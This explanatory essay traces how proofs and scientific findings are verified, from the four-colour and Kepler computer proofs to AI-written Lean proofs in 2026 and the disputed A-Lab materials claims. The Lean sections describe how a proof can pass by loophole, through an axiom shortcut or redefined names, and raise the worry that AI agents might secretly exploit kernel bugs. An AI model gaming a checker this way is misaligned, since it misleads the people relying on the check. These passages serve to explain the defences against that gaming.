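In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to satisfy themselves that the four-colour theorem was true. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) describes how they began to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. Checking reducibility would have meant typing in almost 1,500 configurations by hand, and they considered the hand-checked part of the proof an even bigger problem. They spent a year on a new proof of the same general kind instead.

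| | Appel and Haken | Robertson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 1,482 | 633 |
| Rules for moving charge | 487 | 32 |
| Check that the set is unavoidable | by hand | by computer, in about 20 minutes |
| Check that its members are reducible | about 1,200 hours | about 3 hours |

The most important change was in the third row. The team wrote the case analysis, some 13,000 lines, in a form a computer could read. They tested reducibility with two independent programs and put the programs and data online for others to run. Thomas reported in 1998 that others had independently verified the whole proof, including the computer part.

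Robertson and colleagues conceded that readers still had to trust the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. They thought a person checking so many cases was far more likely to make a mistake than different computers were to all make the same error. This is another use of convergence, and it is a good answer to worries about faulty machines. It doesn't address mistakes in the programs themselves, which every machine would repeat, and the team admitted that a program is much harder to check than a mathematical proof of the same length.

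### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which a mathematician writes a proof so that a computer can check every step of the reasoning. The programs in the earlier proofs only tested configurations.

Here is a complete proof in Coq, a French proof assistant now called Rocq, that if A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C.

```
Theorem chain : forall A B C : Prop,
  (A -> B) -> (B -> C) -> (A -> C).
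Proof.
  intros A B C f g a.
  exact (g (f a)).
Qed.
```

The first two lines state the theorem. Coq treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The line that begins with `intros` names the assumptions: *f* is a proof that A implies B, *g* is a proof that B implies C, and *a* is a proof of A. Applying *f* to *a* gives a proof of B, and applying *g* to the result gives a proof of C. If we wrote `f (g a)` instead, Coq would reject it, because *g* takes a proof of B and *a* is a proof of A.

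Nobody writes a long proof entirely in such small steps. Proof assistants have commands, called tactics, that search for the steps automatically. Tactics can be complicated programs with mistakes in them, but the mistakes are usually harmless because a small part of the software, the kernel, checks every step of the proof a tactic proposes before accepting it. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

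This principle is known as the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began building an early system for checking proofs in the late 1960s. A system meets the criterion if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check. Sceptics can then write their own checker. It doesn't matter how long or obscure the search for a proof is if the result is easy to check, as with factorising a number.

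HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of about 400 lines, which a programmer can read in a day. Coq's kernel is far larger because its logic is richer, and Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that users had found about one critical bug a year in it. Anyone who relies on a formal proof also has to confirm that the theorem written in code is the one that was announced, because a kernel would also accept a proof of a weaker theorem, such as that four colours suffice for every map with three countries.

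### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, turned Robertson and colleagues' approach into a formal proof in Coq. He finished the proof, which has about 60,000 lines, in September 2004 and announced it the following year.

Gonthier could not write out hundreds of thousands of colourings as separate logical steps, so he wrote a program in Coq's own language to test whether a configuration is reducible. The earlier teams had asked readers to trust that their programs were correct, but Gonthier proved that any configuration that passes his program's test is reducible. Coq could then run the program on all 633 configurations and count the results as part of the proof.

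In their notes on the problem, *Problem 2.1*, Toft and Jensen point out that the software is a general proof checker, not tailored to the four-colour theorem. This makes it easier to trust, because other people use the same kernel for unrelated theorems and have good reason to report its faults, whereas hardly anyone would use a program for testing map configurations for any other purpose.

A reader can also check that the formal statement matches the four-colour theorem. Gonthier's Coq definitions of "map" and "four-colourable" can be compared with the ordinary meanings of the words without reading the rest of the 60,000 lines.

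Wilson thought doubters could now at last consider the theorem proved. The other complaint still stood in September 2026, when Cook wrote that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true but no one has found a proof that lets a reader see why. Gonthier's work therefore supports part of Thurston's argument, that mathematicians can be certain of a result without understanding it, and that they want both.

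Formal proof is still not a general requirement, even for this problem. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result that gives a much faster way of colouring maps. They used more than 8,200 configurations, and their C++ programs had to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups. A 256-core machine runs all the checks in a couple of hours. They decided against a formal proof because the calculation needs a language as fast as C++, and they know of no proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries. They published the code and wrote the paper so that people could verify everything except the running of the programs. They also had Google's AI model Gemini check it, but noted that this guarantees nothing. Readers therefore have to trust roughly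 what they had to trust in Robertson and colleagues' 1996 proof.

### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The claim is hard to prove because there are infinitely many irregular arrangements, and some of them pack the balls around one point more tightly than the pyramid does.

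Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced a proof in August 1998, completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. It is structured like the four-colour proof. Hales gave each ball a score that depends on how tightly its neighbours surround it, and showed that any counterexample must contain one of about 5,000 patterns of neighbouring balls. Computers then ruled out the patterns by showing that their scores were too low. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

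The calculations for the Kepler conjecture were harder to trust than those for the four-colour theorem. Map colourings involve only whole numbers, but distances between balls can take any value, and computers round decimals. Hales therefore used interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity.

Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 1 is greater than 0.4 for every x between 0 and 1. Over the whole range, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the sum is at least 0, which is not enough. We can cut the range into pieces and try again:

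| Range of x | Smallest x² | Smallest −x | Sum is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5625 | −1 | 0.5625 |

Each piece passes, so the inequality holds for all infinitely many values of x. Hales needed hundreds of inequalities, many with six variables, and the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of variables.

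The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the paper to a panel of twelve referees. In 2003, after more than four years, they reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor wrote to Hales that they had run out of energy. The 99% was a statement of their confidence, not a calculated figure. Outsiders could examine the method behind LIGO's false alarm rate, but nobody could say how the referees' remaining 1% was divided between the text and the code. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof the next year.

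### Flyspeck

In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the conjecture, and predicted that it would take about 20 person-years. He reorganised the 1998 proof to make it easier to formalise, and in 2010 he and his colleagues published a list of corrections to the original.

They finished on 10 August 2014, and the paper describing the proof has 22 authors. The proof takes up hundreds of thousands of lines, most of them in HOL Light. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time, or roughly a week on 32 processors. By contrast, the statement that they proved is short. Let V be any set of points at least 2 units apart, which are the centres of balls with a radius of 1. Then there is a constant *c* such that, for every distance *r* of at least 1,

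number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c × r².

A sphere of radius *r* has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the first term on the right limits the balls to π/√18 of the space. The second term allows for balls near the sphere's surface and matters less as *r* grows. Someone who understands this line and trusts the kernel doesn't need to read the rest.

The team established one part of the proof, the complete list of patterns, in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and then imported the result into HOL Light as an assumption. Neither kernel could confirm that the two versions of the result meant the same thing, so a careful reader has to compare them. This takes far less work than the check that the referees could not complete.

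### How long acceptance took

| | Four-colour theorem | Kepler conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Proof announced | July 1976 | August 1998 |
| Proof published | December 1977 | 2005 and 2006 |
| Formal proof finished | September 2004 | August 2014 |
| Years from announcement to formal proof | 28 | 16 |

Many mathematicians were convinced much earlier. William Tutte, a leading expert on colouring problems, had doubted that Appel and Haken's approach would work, but he endorsed their proof almost immediately. *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023), a blog post, says that by 1989, when Appel and Haken published a corrected version as a book, almost everyone agreed that they had dealt with the errors. It attributes full acceptance to the simpler proofs of the 1990s. By that account, the wait was closer to 20 years than 28. Publishing the proof of the Kepler conjecture did little to settle whether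 it was correct, because the referees had already said which part they could not certify.

In both cases, the doubts ended although nobody had checked the whole original proof by hand. Robertson's team gave up checking Appel and Haken's proof, and Hales's referees gave up checking his. A new version of each proof, designed for checking, convinced the remaining sceptics. These versions were slow to write because people had to supply the detail that a kernel needs. The AI systems behind several of the proofs of 2026 could write much of that detail themselves, in a newer proof assistant called Lean.

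## AI proofs in 2026: what "checked in Lean" has to mean

Lean is a proof assistant like Coq. Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed, so someone who wants to prove a fact about prime numbers doesn't have to start by defining them. Lean's creator puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

In 2026 AI systems became able to write very long Lean proofs. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that a Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company's model took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Hales's team had taken eleven years to produce the formal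 proof of the Kepler conjecture.

More announcements followed, and in November the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explained how to interpret them. Its author recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the announced theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
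3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Fermat's Last Theorem with a zero in it

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a faulty version in Lean, which is equivalent to this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
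```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The statement is false, even though the code looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a and b to be greater than 0 would fix the statement.

People would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. A mistake that makes a statement true but too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixes the zero problem but also adds the condition that c is no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is obviously larger than cⁿ, and the kernel will rightly accept a proof of a few lines that has nothing to do with Fermat's problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended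 statement. Someone has to confirm that separately, with a statement check.

Checking the statement may also show that it is accurate but narrower than the headline. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, settles the official Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. With such a force, the equations can break down in a fluid that starts smooth and at rest, but the proof does not show that they can break down without one.

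Checking the statement of Fermat's theorem means reading two lines. Other theorems involve objects that Mathlib does not yet define, so the reader also has to read the definitions. One draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional entries on the list.

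The author thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument against some mistakes, because if a faulty definition left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But a list with extra entries would still contain every group that belongs on it, so a definition that is too broad could go unnoticed.

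### From compiling to proving

When Lean compiles a file, it translates the code and passes each proof to the kernel. Repeating this can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked the Xena author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author ran the code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete files, but the computer soon ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. De Moura knows of one project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries with over a billion, and says that the current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels will not work at that size.

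Code can compile without proving anything. Here is a two-line "proof" of the false statement above:

```
axiom shortcut : FermatsLastTheorem
theorem fermat : FermatsLastTheorem := shortcut
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The first line declares the theorem to be an axiom, and the second cites it. Lean compiles both lines without an error, but the command `#print axioms fermat` lists `shortcut` among the assumptions. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another allows a choice of an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns objects that a mathematician has decided to regard as the same. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to use no other axioms and to check that the build includes the file with the main theorem.

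A programmer can also give a familiar name or symbol a new meaning, so that the final theorem looks right to anyone who has not read the earlier code. A tool called `comparator` guards against this. Someone other than the author of the proof writes a short "challenge" file, which states the theorem using trusted definitions and leaves the proof blank. The tool then checks whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Lean's manual recommends `comparator` for any proof that may be "malicious", a category in which it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The recommendation is sensible even if no AI system intends harm, because a system that has learned to get its code accepted may find a loophole instead of a proof.

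### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is also a program, so a bug in it may let it accept a false theorem. Lean users had long guarded against this by checking important proofs with several kernels written by different people, who were unlikely to make the same mistake. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that this worked well for years and that very few serious bugs turned up.

In the summer of 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs. People used them to find several in Lean's kernel, in the other kernels for Lean and in other proof assistants. De Moura published two accounts of what had gone wrong in August. Some users worried that an AI agent might secretly exploit a bug when a real proof was too hard. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this without being asked, though he has seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

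Lean's developers responded by encouraging more people to write kernels, and a public collection now has 36. They also began to simplify Lean's logic. But all 36 kernels could be wrong if the logic they share has a flaw. As a long-term solution, Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

Breitner's first attempt, at the end of July, was a kernel that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but it was too slow. His next kernel, con-leche, has a proof that covers its whole method in advance. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

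The proof interprets everything in Lean as a set. Each statement corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement corresponds to an element of that set. The set for a false statement, such as 0 = 1, is empty. Whenever con-leche accepts a proof, the statement's set must contain the corresponding element, so con-leche can't accept a proof that 0 = 1. The guarantee doesn't slow down checking, and con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

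A compiler translates con-leche's source code into machine instructions, and a compiler bug could undo the guarantee. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. The two versions rely on different compilers, so both are very unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

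Readers still have to take some things on trust. The guarantee assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. Mathematicians generally assume this anyway, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Using Lean's official kernel to check the proof about con-leche is partly circular, although a bug in that kernel would now matter only if it affected that particular proof. Tymoczko's point that a computer proof depends on experience with physical machines still holds. No kernel, verified or not, can do the statement check.

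### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading the Lean code would take almost 600 days.

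The statement was much easier to check, because Mathlib already contained it as a two-line definition. Under this definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The code writes the excluded even numbers as −2 × (n + 1), where n is a natural number. Natural numbers start at 0 here too, so the first excluded number is −2. Excluding 1 is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib fills one in. The 1/2 is also worth checking, because Lean rounds it down to 0 when working with natural numbers. Here it is a real number, so it means one half.

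Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before Alpöge's proof existed, so they could not have fitted it to the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that the release also contains four statements of its own, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. People had to check these four afresh, but they fit in one short file.

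Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded when each check finished on the day of the release:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | 16:43 |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | all accepted | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a separately written kernel | accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche | accepted | 21:19 |
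| Compare the five theorems with a challenge file | all match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another separate kernel | all accepted | about 21:55 |

The theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with a definition.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Lean4lean hit its limit on the number of steps in five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem was evidence against the proof, but both show why it is useful to publish full logs instead of a list of passes.

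On the afternoon of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of the Xena post's criteria. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. A second comparison tool had given the same result for the statement, and more kernels, including con-ron, had accepted the proof. These kernels worked from an exported file that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

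Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who also checked the proof, used Claude to run their tests. A shared fault would have been a reasonable worry if those had been the only checks, but nanoda and lean4lean are older than con-leche and have different authors. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can also download the exported proof and test it without Claude. The checks took about a day and left much less doubt than remained after referees had spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

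### A shorter proof five days later

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also tested a shorter version that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on 25 November. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A second edition, laid out to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein compiled the 76,000-line version, compared its statements with the challenge file and ran it through six kernels, all of which accepted it. The comparison and kernel checks together took five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland repeated the test with one and got the same result.

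The short version is a rewriting of the long one, so it doesn't provide the independent evidence that a proof by a different route would. Its practical advantage over the long version is that far more people have a computer that can check it. It has 76,000 lines, which is not much longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most of the AI proofs of 2026 have not had a check like this. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

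About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the whole conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume that it proves the main result. The Xena author's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

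OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and a kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Readers of the papers without code are in much the same position as the first readers of Kempe's flawed proof. The Xena author had no reason to think that the papers with code would fail the four tests, but as of 12 November nobody had applied the tests systematically.

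The 4,000 attempts would matter a lot if these were experimental results, as repeated attempts did in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment. If a theorem has a complete formal proof, failed attempts don't make that proof any weaker. But they do matter for a paper that nobody has checked, because a system that tackles thousands of hard problems has many chances to produce a convincing argument with a mistake in it, and a reader can't tell from the paper alone how often that happens.

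Before the release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The blog post *A Modest Proposal* reports that AGMAI wanted companies to disclose how they obtained their results and to stop using unreleased models to solve research problems. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the second demand while using the group to appear legitimate.

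### The Yang–Mills theorem that was too weak

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarises interviews by The Verge, describes a different publication plan for each. OpenAI published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, straight away. For a result in computer science, it planned to set up an outside group to explain the work. It kept the third result private and left an outside committee to decide how to publish it.

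The third result was about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. They had calculated with the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's model had produced such a proof for the "pure" theory, without matter. A Millennium Prize problem requires this proof and also a proof that the theory has a property called the mass gap, which the result did not cover.

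The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the committee of five physicists. In a 3 November update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This was much harder than for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib did not already contain a vetted definition.

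They found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak", because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem claiming that something exists is especially easy to weaken by accident, because leaving out one condition is enough. For example, nobody knows whether there is an odd perfect number, meaning an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. If a formal statement left out the word "odd", the number 6 would satisfy it, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The committee wrote stronger tests that a true Yang–Mills theory would have to meet, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

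They also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker such as Lean could not have detected this, because it checks only whether each step is valid, not who thought of it first.

### The quarrel over withholding the proof

Other mathematicians could not see the proof while the committee worked. AGMAI objected within a day of the announcement, in a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. The group expressed great respect for the committee but argued that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, and it also said that version was complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" for further delay. Many of the researchers who spoke to The Verge questioned why OpenAI should choose the experts who would control the process.

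Lausson reported on 5 November that the committee hoped to publish the Lean code the following week, but that the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait (*Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, 2026). Lausson later reported that the code came out on 10 November with part of the material still missing (*Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, 2026).

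On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed, and defended the delay. Douglas and colleagues wrote that they had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim, and had felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone. They pointed out that arXiv also holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them, and argued that their own questions were harder and needed more time. The weak theorem and the missing credit had persuaded them that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because readers then get the proof with an account of what it establishes. But they accepted that a group applying such a policy should not also set it, and promised that until physicists had discussed the question openly, they would not hold anything back.

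The committee's findings strongly support expert assessment, but they are a weaker argument for secrecy, because people outside the committee might have found the same problems, perhaps sooner. Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof within a day because they could download it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Riemann statement was ready and the Yang–Mills one needed specialists. A public release could also have led many people to believe a stronger claim than the code supported. Marking material as unassessed deals with much of that risk without giving a few chosen experts a head start. The committee's final policy therefore seems better than its original one.

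### The Fields medallists' objection

Some mathematicians object to AI proofs even when the proofs are correct. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists acknowledge that AI models can now solve major open problems. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarises their main argument that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A famous problem matters because whoever solves it has usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the idea until, years later, students can learn it from a textbook.

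The medallists fear that companies will produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can absorb them. They complain that companies rush out announcements without writing proper papers, identifying what is new or citing earlier work. They also worry about students, who develop research skills by struggling with problems.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and a member of AGMAI, published his reasons for not signing. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' ideas of understanding and of a valid proof have changed before. They came to accept symbolic algebra, computer-assisted proofs, and the original classification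 of finite simple groups, whose thousands of pages no individual could fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will likewise have to work together to interpret AI proofs, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

A certified theorem is also useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results that hold if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime, and showed that it always gives the right answer if the hypothesis holds. Since November 2026, these results no longer depend on that assumption. Certification also lets people outside the company rely on the theorem without trusting the company's announcements.

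Explaining the Riemann proof has been much slower than certifying it. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, but proved none of them outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and shows how they fit together. However, the hardest component, an estimate about prime numbers, still depends on long stretches of Lean code that few people have studied.

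The medallists' complaints about haste and credit are well supported, since OpenAI released papers with unfinished code in October and the Yang–Mills committee found that earlier work had not been properly credited. Their larger prediction, that a flood of answers will leave mathematics with fewer new ideas, is much harder to assess. The Riemann proof may provide evidence for or against this prediction, depending on whether number theorists can turn the proof into methods for use on other problems.

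## AI findings in biology and materials: what laboratory tests have shown

Chemists and biologists test an AI finding by making something, measuring it and interpreting the measurement. They have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can establish within hours whether a proof is valid. The interpretation can be wrong even when the experiment goes well, as happened at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California.

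### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab, which combines AI software with robots, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. The developers took their targets from databases of compounds predicted by calculation to be stable. Models trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product. If a recipe failed, another program proposed a new one.

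To identify each product, the A-Lab shone X-rays on the powder and recorded how strongly it scattered them at each angle. Every crystalline compound produces its own set of peaks in the scattering, and a mixture produces the peaks of all the compounds in it. The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it calculated patterns from their predicted structures. Machine-learning models then estimated which compounds the powder contained and in what proportions. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, the powder version of the fitting that crystallographers do with proteins. The A-Lab kept trying recipes until the target made up more than half of the powder or it ran out of recipes.

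### Known compounds in a tidier arrangement

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media, according to Chemistry World (2024), and Leslie Schoop of Princeton offered to help with a fuller study. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab's team had made partly by hand. They concluded that none of the 43 was new.

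The A-Lab's team had classified 36 of the 43 as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of those 36, and several problems with some.

| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, although a known compound has the same atoms in a random arrangement | 24 |
| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
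| Structure used for the match differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already on record | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, is the clearest example of the most common problem. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel atoms take fixed places in a repeating arrangement. But chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same places. The predicted order would produce an extra peak at about 21°, which the A-Lab's X-ray pattern did not have.

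The spacing of the atoms also fitted a random mixture. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 Å wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide, and mixtures fall in between in proportion to their nickel content. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel among its metal atoms should be

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, so 25% of these metal atoms were nickel. The robots had therefore mixed and heated the powder correctly, but they had made a known material.

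Five other compounds were related to the pigment Naples Yellow. For one of them, the ordered and random versions have almost identical X-ray patterns, so even a perfect match could not have shown which one the A-Lab had made.

### The check that was missing

The A-Lab's software checked whether the target compound could explain the measured pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that it should also have checked whether known compounds could, including leftover starting powders and other products that might form from the same ingredients. In Fisher's terms, the A-Lab's team claimed dozens of discoveries without properly testing the null hypothesis that the crucible contained nothing new.

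The database of targets made this mistake more likely. It lists only ordered structures, because the calculations cannot represent an atomic site that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. Many known compounds have atoms arranged randomly across such sites, so a program that searches the database for gaps can classify an ordered version of one as a new material. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical patterns because they were variants of the same compound.

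Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robotics, but checking whether a material exists requires the best available analysis.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They changed the title from *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* to one about "inorganic materials". They also removed a compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40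 and called the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could produce much the same pattern.

The two sides still count successes differently. The corrected paper treats a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered version of the compound or a partly random one, so it still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a success. The A-Lab is good by that standard at making a compound with a requested composition, but little evidence remains that it discovered any new ones.

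### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

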